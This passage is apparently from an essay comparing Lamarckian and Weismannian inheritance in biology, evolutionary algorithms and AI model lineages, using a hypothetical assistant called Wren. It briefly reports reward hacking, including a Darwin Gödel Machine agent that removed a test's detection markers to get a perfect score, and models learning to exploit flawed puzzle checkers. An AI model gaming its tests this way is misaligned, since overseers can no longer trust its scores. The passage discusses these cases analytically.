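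The adapted lineage can rescue the population only because it doesn't learn. Lo and Zhao assume that it keeps its original behaviour. If it learned from the same evaluator, it would drift away from 0.60 along with the other lineages, and selection would have nothing better to favour. This is an argument for keeping some lineages behind a barrier that blocks such learning, but the barrier helps only if the lineage behind it already has the right behaviour.

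A company with a single line of models has no such lineage. Several companies might not have one either, if they all train on the same flawed test. Customers could do the selecting by moving to a better product, but only if somebody offers one and they can tell it is better.

Lo and Zhao use the Darwin Gödel Machine, the system of self-modifying coding agents that Boudry and Müller's group argued about, to illustrate the problem. One of its agents got a perfect score on a test for made-up tool use by removing the markers the test used to detect it. The agent's descendants could have inherited the change as an improvement.

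In this model, however, the evaluator's target never changes, whereas a developer can correct a faulty reward, as Cursor did. The figures in the table therefore show how slow correction would be if it depended entirely on competition, and are not forecasts of how long an AI lineage would stay wrong.

### When a barrier does better

After a single permanent change, a useful lesson stays useful forever. Rivoire and Leibler (2013), in *A Model for the Generation and Transmission of Variations in Evolution*, studied a harder case in which the best value of a trait keeps moving:

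x(t) = a·x(t−1) + random shock

The number a measures how well one generation's conditions predict the next generation's. If a is 0.9 and the best value is currently 10 units above its long-run average, it will be 9 units above on average in the next generation and 8.1 in the one after. If a is zero, the current value does not help predict the next. The size of the fluctuations also matters, relative to how far an individual can be from the best value and still reproduce reasonably well.

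Rivoire and Leibler define the genotype as whatever individuals pass on, and the phenotype as whatever determines their survival and reproduction. These definitions don't depend on the material, so methylation counts as part of the genotype if offspring inherit it. This avoids much of the argument about what to call a genotype in culture or in a language model, though anyone applying the definitions still has to decide what counts as genotype and what counts as phenotype.

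In their first comparison, a child can inherit from both:

child's genotype = k × parent's genotype + ω × parent's phenotype + chance variation

If ω is zero, nothing that happens to the parent's body reaches the child, as Weismann's rule requires. Rivoire and Leibler calculated which values of k and ω give a population the highest long-run growth rate, and found that the best ω falls to zero at two extremes.

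At one extreme, conditions in successive generations are unrelated. The best k is then also zero, but this is hardly a protected germline, because neither the parent's genotype nor its body is useful to the child.

The other extreme is a constant environment. The genotype is already right, and a parent's body differs from it only through accidents of development, so passing on those differences would make the genotype worse. A barrier like Weismann's is best in this case. Rivoire and Leibler suggest that this might apply to "housekeeping" genes, which are needed in every environment.

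In between, some inheritance from the body usually helps, even though no individual in this comparison learns anything and bodies vary purely by chance. Individuals whose chance variations suit current conditions have more offspring, so the bodies of successful parents contain some information about what those conditions favour. Passing on that information helps if the next generation's conditions are similar.

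Rivoire and Leibler's second comparison is closer to learning. Parents receive an imperfect cue about their surroundings and can use it either to adjust their own bodies or to change what their children inherit. In all eight combinations of noise levels they tried, inheritance became the better choice as the environment became more predictable (higher *a*). When conditions changed too unpredictably, it was better for individuals to adjust their own bodies.

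The accounting company faces a similar choice with the printing fix. It can have Wren 1 use the fix within a single conversation, or it can train the fix into Wren 2. Unlike the organisms in this comparison, the company can do both. It could also store the fix as a note that Wren reads when a customer asks about printing, and delete the note when the software changes.

Rivoire and Leibler also worked out how far to trust an inheritance when a new cue disagrees with it. In a special case where only individuals with exactly the right trait can reproduce, the answer is the same as the Kalman filter, an algorithm that engineers use to guide aircraft by combining a prediction from past positions with readings from imperfect sensors. If V is the variance of the environment's random shocks and E is the variance of the errors in the cue, the best estimate is:

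aE/(E + V) × inherited value + V/(E + V) × cue

Suppose a = 0.9 and V = 1. If the cue is poor (E = 3), the inherited value should have a weight of 0.675 and the cue 0.25. If the cue is good (E = 0.25), the inherited value should have a weight of 0.18 and the cue 0.8.

This qualifies Lo and Zhao's result that a higher λ is always better. When lessons are noisy, a lineage that adopts each one completely inherits the noise along with the information. A week of ratings from a few dozen customers is a poor cue to what Wren's customers need, so the company should let those ratings change the model only slightly. The company could safely make a larger change after a year of ratings from thousands of customers, provided the ratings measured what customers need.

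Rivoire and Leibler's model leaves out the resources needed to build and run a system of inheritance, and they acknowledge that organisms could not evolve a separate system for every trait. The model therefore does little to explain why a mouse has a single barrier against inheriting nearly all acquired traits. It may be more useful to developers, who can more easily keep some traits in a base model, others in an adapter and others in notes.

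### Environments that switch back and forth

Many environments alternate between a few conditions, such as wet and dry spells. In *The Inheritance of Phenotypes* (1996), Lachmann and Jablonka modelled spontaneous and environmentally induced heritable changes in environments that repeat every two to 100 generations. Such cycles are often too short for genetic mutation to keep up with but long enough for a parent's experience to be useful to its young.

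Inheriting a parent's acquired traits helps more often when conditions last longer. Suppose conditions alternate every ten generations and every parent adapts to its own. Nine generations out of ten will inherit a suitable trait, and one will inherit the wrong one. If conditions alternate every two generations, half will inherit the wrong one. If they alternate every generation, all of them will, even though the environment is perfectly predictable and parents could help their young by passing on the opposite of what they had learned.

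An organism can also adjust to its surroundings without help from its parents. *The adaptive advantage of phenotypic memory in changing environments* (Oborny, Molnár and colleagues, 1995) compared organisms that had a fixed trait, organisms that adjusted completely to their own conditions, and organisms that kept an induced trait for several generations after the conditions that caused it had gone. Keeping the induced trait could be the best strategy in randomly changing environments, even against organisms that were very good at adjusting.

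These early models mostly considered induced traits that were useful, at least when parents acquired them. Osmanović, Rabin and Soen (2025) also allowed for harmful ones in *A Model of Epigenetic Inheritance Accounts for Unexpected Adaptation to Unforeseen Challenges*. In their model, individuals change continuously during their lives and pass their current state to their offspring. The changes can be random, or they can move the individual toward a higher or lower risk of death.

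In an unchanging environment, the population is largest when individuals do not change at all, which agrees with Rivoire and Leibler's result for constant conditions. But real organisms always vary somewhat, and a helpful response then increases the population by correcting some of the random variation.

When conditions switch back and forth, the effect of inheriting acquired changes depends on how often they switch. If conditions stay the same for more than a few generations, this inheritance mostly helps, as Lachmann and Jablonka had also found. If they switch about once a generation, newborns often start further from the best state than they would without it, and more of them die at first. A strong enough response during life can make up for this, so a bad inheritance harms fast learners less.

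Osmanović and colleagues also modelled an environment that keeps getting worse in the same direction. Helpful acquired changes then benefit both the parents, who live longer, and the young, who start out better adapted. Inheriting these changes can save a population that would otherwise die out. A small amount of random change or a slight tendency to respond in the wrong way can also help, because both make the population more varied and leave a few individuals near the new best state. Large amounts of either are harmful.

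Osmanović and colleagues compared the model with three laboratory experiments. In one, researchers had rewired yeast so that glucose switched off a gene the cells needed to make an essential nutrient, a problem yeast had not evolved to handle. The population collapsed when the researchers switched its food to glucose, but recovered within about 10 to 20 generations. The model reproduced this pattern when cells acquired and inherited random changes, but not when they had a ready-made helpful response. Osmanović and colleagues estimate that ordinary mutations would be about a thousand times too slow, even if a mutation at any of a thousand places in the genome could solve the problem.

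This gives limited support to the idea that acquired changes can help without being directed at a need. The researchers adjusted the model's settings to fit each experiment, so the match shows that their explanation could work but doesn't rule out others.

A constant environment favours a barrier once a lineage has found what works, but may favour inheriting acquired traits until then. Carja and Plotkin (2017), in *The evolutionary advantage of heritable phenotypic heterogeneity*, studied a new genetic variant that lets its carriers take several forms in a population where everyone else has only one. In constant environments, the variant was more likely to take over when offspring tended to keep their parent's form. If some of the new forms are better than the old one, offspring that inherit a good form keep benefiting from it. This is consistent with Rivoire and Leibler's result because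 they considered a population that had already settled on the best trait.

### When a parent's lesson is worth inheriting

The woodland plant *Campanulastrum americanum* grows both in shade and in the open, but most seeds fall close to the mother plant, so her conditions are a good guide to theirs. Danchin and colleagues describe an experiment in which seeds planted in their mother's light conditions had 3.4 times higher fitness than sibling seeds planted in the other conditions. Preparing seeds for the mother's conditions therefore usually helps them. If birds carried the seeds for miles, the same preparation would often be a handicap.

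The models have much the same logic. Suppose an inherited lesson adds B to a child's growth if conditions stay the same and subtracts C if they change, and the probability that they stay the same is s. Inheriting the lesson then helps on average if:

sB > (1 − s)C, or equivalently s > C/(B + C)

If a bad inheritance hurts as much as a good one helps, inheriting is worthwhile only when conditions stay the same more than half the time. If it hurts four times as much, they must stay the same more than 80 per cent of the time. A child that can quickly learn for itself gains less from a good inheritance and loses less from a bad one, so both B and C shrink.

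This assumes that the parent learned something useful. If what it learned was wrong even for the parent, B is negative, and in a stable environment it will be wrong for the child too. Inherited learning helps when the parent's environment predicts the child's and the learned change is an improvement. Lo and Zhao's two versions differ only in whether the change is an improvement, while Rivoire and Leibler mainly vary how well the parent's environment predicts the child's.

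How long a lesson should last depends on how quickly conditions change. The review *Early in life effects and heredity* points out that non-genetic inheritance is easy to reverse, which is useful when conditions change quickly, though people often treat it as a weakness. DNA is better for lessons that stay true for a very long time. Danchin and colleagues argue that organisms should do best when the fidelity of each kind of inheritance matches the pace of the changes it deals with.

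Wren's traits also need to change at different rates. The rule that it must not reveal one customer's accounts to another should hold for every release, so the company has good reason to protect that rule from what Wren learns at work. The menu layout may last for several releases, so skill with the menus is worth inheriting. The printing fix could be out of date by next month. If the company passes on every trait, or returns to Wren Base for all of them, it ignores these differences.

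### What to measure in an AI lineage

To find out whether inheritance helps a particular AI lineage, a developer first needs to know how quickly lessons go out of date. The accounting company could save a sample of customers' questions from each release period, fine-tune a separate copy of Wren Base for each period, and test each copy on questions from later periods. Suppose the copy trained for spring beats Wren Base by 20 percentage points on spring's questions, by 16 on summer's and by 13 on autumn's. Its advantage shrinks by about a fifth each time, which suggests an a of roughly 0.8 per release. The company should measure this separately for menus, tax rules and other kinds of knowledge, because some lessons may last for years and others for days, and an average could hide the difference.

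The result would also depend on the length of a generation. Programmers' needs rarely change much within Cursor's five-hour cycle, so the conditions for one version predict the conditions for the next extremely well. On this measure Cursor is an almost ideal case for inheriting what a model has learned, and the main worry is the quality of its rewards. A company that releases a model once a year also has to worry that conditions will change between releases.

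In *Darwinian selection of host and bacteria supports emergence of Lamarckian-like adaptation*, Osmanovic, Kessler and colleagues (2018) devised a comparison that can measure whether inheriting acquired traits helps simulated animals that carry bacteria. A toxin kills the more sensitive bacteria during an animal's life, and the animal passes the more resistant survivors to its young. The young may then cope better with the toxin because they inherited these bacteria, or because their parents were tougher to begin with.

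To separate these explanations, the researchers took the parents that had survived, reset them to their state before the exposure, and exposed both the reset parents and the offspring to the toxin. They then calculated:

L = (offspring's survival rate ÷ reset parents' survival rate) − 1

If 60 per cent of the offspring survive and 50 per cent of the reset parents do, L is 0.2. Both groups share any advantage the parents had from the start, so a positive L shows that what the parents acquired during their lives helped their young. In the simulations, L was positive and rose with the amount of toxin.

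A developer can reset a parent exactly by loading an earlier checkpoint. The accounting company could train two candidates for Wren 2 with the same new data and computing power, one starting from Wren 1 and the other from Wren Base. It would then test both on questions from the period after Wren 2's release. If the candidate from Wren 1 solved 66 per cent of customers' problems and the other solved 60 per cent, L would be 0.1. A negative L would mean that inheriting Wren 1's acquired traits had lowered performance.

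This comparison would show whether the inherited traits were useful, which a count of apologies would not. It would test only inheritance through weights, because both candidates learn from the same data.

The company should calculate L twice, once using customers' ratings and once using a measure not used in training, such as accountants' checks on whether the problem was solved. If L is positive for the ratings but negative for the accountants' checks, Wren is adapting to the wrong target. Repeating the test over several releases would show whether the benefit grows, fades or turns into harm.

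## What evolutionary algorithms show when learned improvements are inherited

Programmers can switch the inheritance of learned improvements on or off and leave everything else the same, which biologists can't do with mice. They have compared the two settings many times using evolutionary algorithms, which imitate natural selection to solve practical problems. An evolutionary algorithm starts with a population of candidate solutions, scores them, and fills the next generation with slightly altered copies of the best. A candidate's stored description is called its genome, and its score is called its fitness.

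The results mostly support the mathematical models' finding that inherited learning helps when conditions are stable. They also show that a population can adapt so quickly to the nearest good solution that it never finds a better one, a danger that Lo and Zhao's model leaves out because it has only one target.

### Memetic algorithms

A memetic algorithm combines evolutionary search with local improvement. Before scoring a candidate, the program makes small changes to it and keeps those that help, much as an animal learns during its life. In the Lamarckian variant, the program writes the improvement back into the genome, so the candidate's offspring start from it. In the Baldwinian variant, the program uses the improved score for selection but leaves the genome unchanged, so the offspring have to make the improvement again. This variant is named after the Baldwin effect, in which learning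 influences selection but does not enter the germline.

A small example shows how the two can lead to different results. Suppose the genome is a position on a line, and the score is the height of the ground there:

| Position | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Height | 4 | 5 | 6 | 5 | 4 | 3 | 7 | 10 | 7 |

There is a low peak at position 2 and a high one at position 7. Local improvement moves a candidate uphill until it reaches a peak, and mutation shifts each child's starting position by up to two places.

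A candidate that starts at 0 climbs to 2 and scores 6. In the Lamarckian variant, its genome becomes 2, and its children start between 0 and 4. They all climb back to 2, so the lineage never reaches the high peak.

In the Baldwinian variant, the genome stays at 0. A child might start at 2 and a grandchild at 4, and both would score 6 because both can climb to the top of the low peak. Selection therefore does not remove the grandchild, although its starting position is worse. If the grandchild's own child starts at 6, it climbs to 7 and scores 10, and its descendants soon take over the population.

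The Lamarckian variant is faster if there is only one hill to climb. Suppose each candidate can climb only one step in its lifetime. A Lamarckian lineage that starts at 0 reaches 1 in the first generation and 2 in the second, even without a useful mutation. A Baldwinian lineage starts from 0 each generation and can't get past 1 until a mutation moves its starting position.

The size of the mutations matters too. If they could shift a child by three places, a Lamarckian lineage could also cross the valley.

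Whitley, Gordon and Mathias (1994), in *Lamarckian Evolution, the Baldwin Effect and Function Optimization*, tested genetic algorithms, a common type of evolutionary algorithm. On some functions, both the Lamarckian variant and a genetic algorithm without learning settled on the same inferior peak, while the Baldwinian variant found the best one. In other cases, the Lamarckian variant's speed was an advantage.

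A program can also write back only some of the improvements. In *Empirical Investigation of the Benefits of Partial Lamarckianism*, Houck, Joines and colleagues (1997) varied the percentage of candidates whose genomes the program updated. Their problems included mathematical functions, facility placement, and the grouping of machines in a factory. Neither writing back every improvement nor writing back none was consistently faster. Updating 20 or 40 per cent of the candidates gave the best combination of quality and speed when the researchers judged each strategy by its worst result, a sensible criterion for someone who doesn't know in advance what kind of problem they have.

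### How learning helps when nobody inherits it

In *How Learning Can Guide Evolution* (1987), Geoffrey Hinton and Steven Nowlan showed that learning can make evolution much faster in the Baldwinian variant, even though every generation has to repeat its parents' learning.

Hinton and Nowlan imagined creatures with 20 switches in their brains, where only one of the 1,048,576 possible combinations was useful. A creature with 19 correct switches did no better than one with none, so selection could not favour any creature over another until one had all 20 correct. A population of 1,000 creatures with random fixed switches would have about a 0.1 per cent chance of including one with the right combination.

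Hinton and Nowlan let genes leave switches undecided. At the start, each gene had a 50 per cent chance of being undecided, and was otherwise equally likely to be correct or wrong. Each creature then had 1,000 attempts to guess its undecided switches. The first generation of 1,000 creatures now had about a 43 per cent chance of including at least one that succeeded. Creatures that found the combination sooner had more offspring, so selection favoured those born with more correct switches. Correct genes spread even though creatures did not pass on their guesses.

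Writing the guesses back into the genome would have been even faster, because the first successful creature could have passed on all 20 correct switches at once. Hinton and Nowlan's experiment shows that learning can guide evolution without Lamarckian inheritance, but not that leaving the genome alone is better when the target is fixed.

The size of the benefit also depends on the starting conditions. Santos, Szathmáry and Fontanari (2015) found that learning gave no advantage on average when half the genes started out correct and half wrong, according to *Meta-Learning by the Baldwin Effect* (Fernando, Sygnowski and colleagues, 2018). Fontanari and Santos later confirmed that learning did speed up evolution under Hinton and Nowlan's original conditions.

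Too much learning can have the opposite effect. Fernando and colleagues also describe a 1991 experiment in which Keesing and Stork evolved the initial weights of neural networks that learned to recognise handwritten digits. Networks that trained for long enough did well from almost any starting point, so better initial weights gave little advantage in selection. With too little training, learning did not guide evolution enough. Varying the amount of training at random worked better than keeping it constant.

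*The Price equation reveals a universal force-metric-bias law of algorithmic learning* (2025) gives another example with strings of bits. Each string changes at random during a learning period but passes on its original version. Its fitness is the probability that these changes will turn it into the target, so selection favours strings that are good starting points.

### When the environment changes

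In *Evolving Learnable Neural Networks Under Changing Environments with Various Rates of Inheritance of Acquired Characters* (1999), Sasaki and Tokoro simulated creatures with small neural networks that had to learn to tell food from poison. They varied how much of the learned change in a parent's network its offspring inherited, including rates between none and all.

When the rules for telling food from poison kept changing, populations that inherited less of what their parents had learned were more stable and adapted better. The population that inherited none did best. The mathematical models would predict this result when what parents learned is often out of date.

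Other experiments have had different results. In its review of earlier work, *Enhancing robot evolution through Lamarckian principles* (Luo, Miras and colleagues, 2023) reports that some Lamarckian algorithms adapted well to changing environments, though they sometimes got stuck on inferior solutions. As in the mathematical models, knowing that the environment changes is not enough to predict which variant will do better.

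### Robots that inherit what their parents learned

In their own experiment, Luo and colleagues evolved both the bodies and the brains of simulated robots. Each robot was built from up to ten blocks and hinges and had to reach two target points within 40 seconds. Each newborn had 280 attempts to improve the program that controlled its hinges, and its fitness was its score after this learning.

In the Lamarckian system, the control settings a robot learned replaced the inherited ones in its genome. In the other system, robots learned in the same way but passed on the settings they had inherited. Luo and colleagues called this second system Darwinian, but in the terminology of memetic algorithms it is Baldwinian, because learning affected which robots reproduced.

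Each system ran 20 times for 30 generations, with 50 robots in the population and 25 newborns in each generation. By the end, the Lamarckian populations had about 25 per cent higher average fitness than the others. They had reached the other system's final level by around generation 14.

A robot's body differed from its parents', so settings learned in their bodies might not have helped it. Luo and colleagues therefore tested the newborns before they had learned anything. The Lamarckian newborns already performed better than those that had not inherited learned settings. *Lamarck's Revenge* (2023), an earlier version of the paper, reported that this was true in almost every generation after the first few. The inherited settings therefore improved performance directly, rather than only helping the robots learn faster.

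Robots that resembled their parents tended to have higher fitness in both systems, especially the Lamarckian one. This makes sense because a way of walking learned with four legs may be of little use to a robot with three. *Lamarckian Evolution of Simulated Modular Robots* (Jelisavcic, Glette and colleagues, 2019) cites similar evidence that inheriting a parent's controller helped more when the offspring kept more of the parent's structure. Language models have a similar limit, since an adapter trained for one base model can't be expected to work with another.

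The Lamarckian population also lost its variety of bodies faster. This did no harm because the task never changed, but Luo and colleagues, who did not test a new environment, warn that such a population might have too little variation left to cope with one.

### Population-based training

Population-based training (PBT) is the best-known Lamarckian method in modern machine learning. Jaderberg, Dalibard and colleagues at DeepMind introduced it in *Population Based Training of Neural Networks* (2017) as a way to choose hyperparameters, the settings that control how a model trains, such as the learning rate. Developers had usually picked these settings by trial and error and often kept them fixed throughout training, although the best values can change as a model improves.

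The accounting company could use PBT on ten copies of Wren Base, each with a different learning rate:

1. **Train.** All ten models train separately for a day.
2. **Compare.** The company gives them the same test.
3. **Copy.** It replaces the two worst models with copies of the two best, including their weights and learning rates.
4. **Perturb.** It multiplies each copy's learning rate by 0.8 or 1.2, and all ten models go back to training.

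After several rounds, most of the models may descend from one or two of the original ten. The learning rates in the best survivor's history also form a schedule that nobody had to plan.

The copying step makes PBT Lamarckian, because a copied model starts with everything the better model has learned so far rather than starting again from Wren Base. PBT mutates only the settings, not the weights, which change through learning. Fernando and colleagues, who included two of PBT's inventors, noted that PBT closely resembles Lamarckian evolution, although the classic version would also mutate the learned weights.

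In 2017, PBT outperformed training the same number of models independently with randomly chosen settings. With 40 models, it raised average performance on a set of three-dimensional games from 93 to 106 per cent of the human level. On four Atari games, it raised performance from 147 to 181 per cent. It also produced a slightly better translation model than a carefully tuned schedule did.

Some of this improvement came from luck. A game-playing model may stumble on a good strategy early, and PBT quickly copies it to the rest of the population. When Jaderberg and colleagues copied weights but left the settings alone, performance still improved somewhat, but copying weights and changing the settings together worked best.

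### The bias towards quick gains

Jaderberg and colleagues acknowledged that PBT is greedy, meaning that it favours whatever improves the score soonest. For example, lowering a model's learning rate usually improves its score immediately, because the model stops overshooting and refines the solution it already has. But a high rate allows large changes, which help the model find good solutions even though they make its performance erratic. PBT therefore tends to copy models whose rates were lowered too early, which can leave the whole population refining a mediocre solution.

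Dalibard and Jaderberg (2021), in *Faster Improvement Rate Population Based Training*, measured the loss in accuracy on ImageNet, a standard image recognition test. A schedule found by PBT led to 71.7 per cent accuracy, compared with 76.6 per cent for one tuned by hand. Their improved method divided the models into groups. One group competed on current scores, while the others competed on how fast models improved when they continued training from the group's weights. This method reached 76.5 per cent.

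Doulazmi, Lehuger and colleagues (2025), in *Multiple-Frequencies Population-Based Training*, showed that PBT can do well in a short experiment but poorly in a longer one. They trained 32 simulated robots on each of five movement tasks. After 50 million steps, PBT was ahead of independent training with random settings on three tasks. After a billion steps, it was behind on four. In one task, a humanoid could learn to run on one leg and then struggle to learn anything better, because almost any change made it fall. Running on one leg is a more realistic version of the low peak in the two-peak example.

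Doulazmi and colleagues also found that PBT could fall behind independent training even when every model had the same fixed settings and PBT copied only weights. Repeated copying had made the models too similar.

Their solution used four groups that copied at different intervals, from every million steps to every 50 million. The slower groups gave unpromising models more time to improve. They could accept weights from a faster group but not its settings, which might have been good only in the short term. This method did best on all five tasks after a billion steps. On one walking task it scored 9,545, compared with 7,005 for independent training and 3,870 for ordinary PBT.

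In *Iterated Population Based Training with Task-Agnostic Restarts*, Chebykin, Alderliesten and Bosman (2025) tried partial inheritance instead. When progress stalls, their method restarts the population. Half of the models get new random weights, and the other half get the best models' weights, shrunk to a fifth of their size and with random noise added. In tests on four image-recognition and movement tasks, this worked substantially better than copying the old weights exactly or discarding them all. Like Houck and colleagues' result, this suggests that the best amount of inheritance can lie between none and all.

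Chebykin and colleagues used networks much smaller than language models and did not test the design that most language models use. Their finding that partial inheritance can work probably applies more widely than the fraction they chose.

### Copying weights between language models

Xu, Petrenko and colleagues provide the most direct evidence about language models in *Population-Based Post-Training for Large Language Models* (November 2026). They trained groups of eight Qwen models by reinforcement learning on tasks whose answers a program could check, including puzzles, mathematics and the use of simulated phone apps. Each model had its own adapter on the same frozen base, so a model that copied another inherited the other's adapter.

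The program had several safeguards against overly greedy selection. Only models that were in the bottom quarter and far behind the best copied another model. Models that were slightly behind kept their weights and changed only their settings. The program also compared models after equal amounts of running time, so that none could win just by training longer.

On Nemotron, a mixture of mathematics, science, programming and instruction-following tasks, copying made a large difference:

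| Training method | Average accuracy of the eight models | Accuracy of the model that did best in validation |
|---|---|---|
| Independent, with fixed settings | 49.3% | 56.8% |
| Changing settings, but no copying | 52.2% | 57.0% |
| Changing settings and copying | 60.6% | 62.0% |

A second run with copying averaged 59.8 per cent, so the result was probably not a fluke. But copying passed on settings as well as weights, and either could have helped.

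Another of their experiments separates the effect of copying the state of training from that of changing the settings. All the models trained on a set of logic puzzles with the same fixed settings, so only copying could make a difference. It raised average accuracy from 75.4 to 77.7 per cent when the settings were good, and from 40.9 to 70.1 per cent when they were poor. With the poor settings, models trained independently improved at first and then got much worse. Copying let a model restart from another that had not deteriorated, or from a good earlier checkpoint.

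Xu and colleagues also trained new models from the base using their Nemotron population's final settings. These did better than models with the original settings but worse than the population that had copied weights. This suggests that the learned weights were valuable, though the comparison is imperfect because the new models kept the same settings throughout training, whereas the population's settings had changed.

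The advantage of copying was smaller for the best individual models than for the average, which matters because a company usually releases only one model. On the puzzles, with good settings, the best model scored 78.0 per cent with independent training and 78.1 per cent with copying. On the harder of two tests of app use, copying gave a higher average, but the model chosen by validation scored 64.2 per cent with copying and 68.4 per cent with independent training. Much of the benefit of copying came from rescuing models that would otherwise have failed.

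### Passing on only the starting weights

In their 2018 paper, Fernando and colleagues compared Baldwinian and Lamarckian inheritance in neural networks that controlled a simulated cheetah. Each network had starting weights and learned by reinforcement during its life. In the Baldwinian runs, its offspring inherited only the starting weights, with small mutations, whereas in the Lamarckian runs they inherited the weights it had learned.

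In the first of the two tasks, the cheetah had to run at a series of target speeds, each slightly faster than the last. Lamarckian inheritance did best because what the cheetah learned at one speed was a good starting point for the next. In the second task, the cheetah had to run forwards and backwards in alternate episodes. Baldwinian inheritance did best there, and the Lamarckian cheetahs learned only to run backwards.

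This is weak evidence because there were only five runs on the direction task, two of them Lamarckian and two Baldwinian. The Baldwinian networks also went back to their starting weights before every episode, while the Lamarckian ones carried their learning from one episode to the next. The failure to run forwards might therefore have come partly from this difference within a lifetime, and not only from inheritance.

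On the direction task, the evolved learning rate rose to between 0.005 and 0.01 in the Baldwinian populations but fell to about 0.00001 in the Lamarckian ones. Baldwinian offspring inherit only a starting point, so selection favours those that learn quickly. Because learning can spoil the finished solution that Lamarckian offspring inherit, selection may favour those that hardly change. A Lamarckian lineage could thus become less able to adapt while its scores stay high.

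Fernando and colleagues also compared Baldwinian evolution with model-agnostic meta-learning (MAML), which uses calculus instead of selection to improve a network's starting weights. MAML trains copies of the network on several tasks, measures how well they do, and adjusts the starting weights so that the next copies learn better. It then discards the trained copies. The two methods did about equally well at teaching networks to fit curves from a few examples.

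An AI developer could do the same with base models by choosing the one that produces the best assistants after fine-tuning. The assistants would then influence the germline without passing on their weights. Re-derivation from a base that never changes also keeps out what each assistant learned, but it gives the lineage no way to improve its starting point.

### What carries over to large models

| Experiment | What worked best | Conditions |
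|---|---|---|
| Whitley, Gordon and Mathias | Learning without write-back, on some functions | An inferior peak that was easy to reach |
| Houck and colleagues | Writing back 20 or 40 per cent of improvements | A wide range of problems |
| Sasaki and Tokoro | No inherited learning | Rules that kept changing |
| Luo and colleagues | Inherited learning | One unchanging task |
| Fernando and colleagues, speed | Inherited learning | Each task close to the last |
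| Fernando and colleagues, direction | Inheriting only starting weights | Opposite tasks in turn |
| Doulazmi and colleagues | Copying at several different intervals | Long training, with tempting early solutions |
| Chebykin and colleagues | Keeping shrunken weights | Restarts after progress had stalled |
| Xu and colleagues | Copying weights and changing settings, on average | Fixed tasks, with a reliable check on the answers |

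The case for inheriting learned weights is strongest within a single round of post-training, because the tasks stay the same, the models share a base, and the developer can check that each copy is better. Xu and colleagues' experiment closely matches these conditions. But most of its runs trained each model for only 66 hours, so it does not show what would happen if a company built one release on another for several years.

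Customers' needs change between releases, so the experiments with changing environments are more relevant. But the changes in those experiments were unusually severe. Accounting software does not reverse its menus every year, and most tax rules carry over from one year to the next. Wren 2 would probably have to unlearn much less than a creature whose food has become poison.

Most companies also have too few models to use the evolutionary remedies for getting stuck. If the accounting company trains only one line of models, there is no slower group to provide a better alternative. Going back to Wren Base might help, but the company would also have to vary the data, the rewards or the settings to have much chance of finding a different solution. In the two-peak example, a candidate that returns to position 0 and climbs in the same way will end up at position 2 again.

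Copying high-scoring models spreads tricks that exploit flaws in the test as efficiently as it spreads skill. Before their experiment, Xu and colleagues found that about half the sliding puzzles in one part of their data had no solution, so a model could get about half of them right by always answering that there was none. They replaced those puzzles and repaired the checking programs for 13 types of problem. Otherwise, a model that had learned the trick might have scored well enough for others to copy it. Real customers' requests are much harder to check than puzzles, so a company that copies its best-rated assistant runs a greater risk of spreading such tricks.

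The accounting company could also try partial inheritance. If it kept Wren 1's adapter separate, it could start three versions of Wren 2, one with the adapter at full strength, one with it at half strength and one without it, then give them the same further training. Halving the adapter would weaken what Wren 1 learned without shrinking the weights of Wren Base, whereas Chebykin and colleagues' method would shrink those too. But it would not separate the good traits from the bad. The half-strength version might apologise less but also know the menus less well, so the company would need to test for both.

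## Whether direct inheritance makes drift and accumulated error worse

A lineage built by sequential fine-tuning never returns to its base, so errors too small to notice in one release might accumulate over many. People use "drift" for at least three ways this could happen. First, traits can be lost by chance in copying, when they are missing from the sample the next model learns from. Second, training a model to do one thing also changes how it does others, which produces chance side effects. Third, a lineage can move steadily towards a flawed target. This third kind isn't due to chance, and Lo and Zhao's model has already shown that it can persist.

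Copying weights loses nothing by chance, because the copy is identical to the original. Chance loss comes from the data route, and it can affect even a company that starts every release from a frozen base. Side effects are the greater worry for sequential fine-tuning, because each release inherits the side effects of all its predecessors.

### Chance loss when models learn from models

In *The evolution of sex for artificial intelligence*, the biologist Giorgio Gilestro treats a model's knowledge as a set of items, such as facts, skills or habits, each with a probability of appearing in its output. To make the next generation, he draws n random samples from the parent and sets each item's probability in the child to its frequency in those samples. If an item appears in three of 100 samples, the child produces it 3 per cent of the time.

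This is the same as the Wright–Fisher process, population genetics' standard account of how gene variants spread or vanish by luck. Gilestro measures diversity as the probability that two items drawn at random from a model are different. Two draws from the child trace back to the same one of the n samples with probability 1/n, in which case they must match. Otherwise they are as likely to differ as two draws from the parent. Expected diversity therefore shrinks by the same factor in every generation:

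diversity after t generations = starting diversity × (1 − 1/n)^t

After 100 generations, about 37 per cent of the original diversity remains with 100 samples per generation (0.99^100), compared with about 99 per cent with 10,000 samples.

Rare items can disappear much sooner than these averages suggest. An item with a probability of one in a thousand has about a 90 per cent chance of not appearing in a sample of 100, and a child model trained without it cannot pass it on. If one customer in a thousand asks about a particular tax relief, Wren 2 will probably learn nothing about it from a hundred of Wren 1's saved answers.

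Adding real examples to each generation's training data counteracts the loss of diversity, as immigration does in a small population. Gilestro found that the effect depends on the number of real examples, not their share of the data. If each generation gets m real examples and many more from its parent, diversity eventually settles at about 2m/(2m + 1) of its level in the real data. One real example per generation preserves about two thirds of the diversity and ten preserve about 95 per cent, whether the parent supplies two hundred examples or two million.

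This result offers only limited reassurance, because ten examples will mostly contain common items. A developer needs about 10,000 real examples in every generation to have even a 63 per cent chance of including an item that occurs once in 10,000. The examples also have to be about the right subject. When Gilestro used a fixed number of real examples on one topic, about half of that topic's rare items survived, compared with 7 per cent when he spread the same number over ten topics.

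Under the Wright–Fisher rule, large training sets lose diversity very slowly. A lineage that passed on two million examples per generation would lose only about 0.005 per cent of its diversity in 100 generations, even with no real examples. A company making a few dozen releases should therefore worry more about losing particular rare skills than about losing general diversity.

Trained networks followed the rule only roughly. Gilestro's sequence-generating networks lost diversity more slowly than predicted because they gave some probability to items they had never seen, including spurious ones. A network that drew handwritten digits lost diversity faster than predicted because it favoured its most common drawings. It started with 30 kinds of digit (ten numerals in three stroke thicknesses). After 15 generations in which each network learned only from the previous one's drawings, only one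 kind remained. When a tenth of each generation's training data was real, all 30 remained. Gilestro's experiments on language models dealt with merging and with learning new skills, so they do not show whether language models lose rare knowledge at the predicted rate.

Earlier researchers called this kind of deterioration model collapse. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) defines it as the decline of generative models as developers train each new generation on more and more AI-generated data. Shumailov and colleagues demonstrated it in 2024, but found only minor damage when they kept 10 per cent of the original data. *Recursive Learning Without Collapse* (2025) describes a separate 2024 finding that collapse does not occur if each generation trains on all the data from previous steps instead of only the latest model's output.

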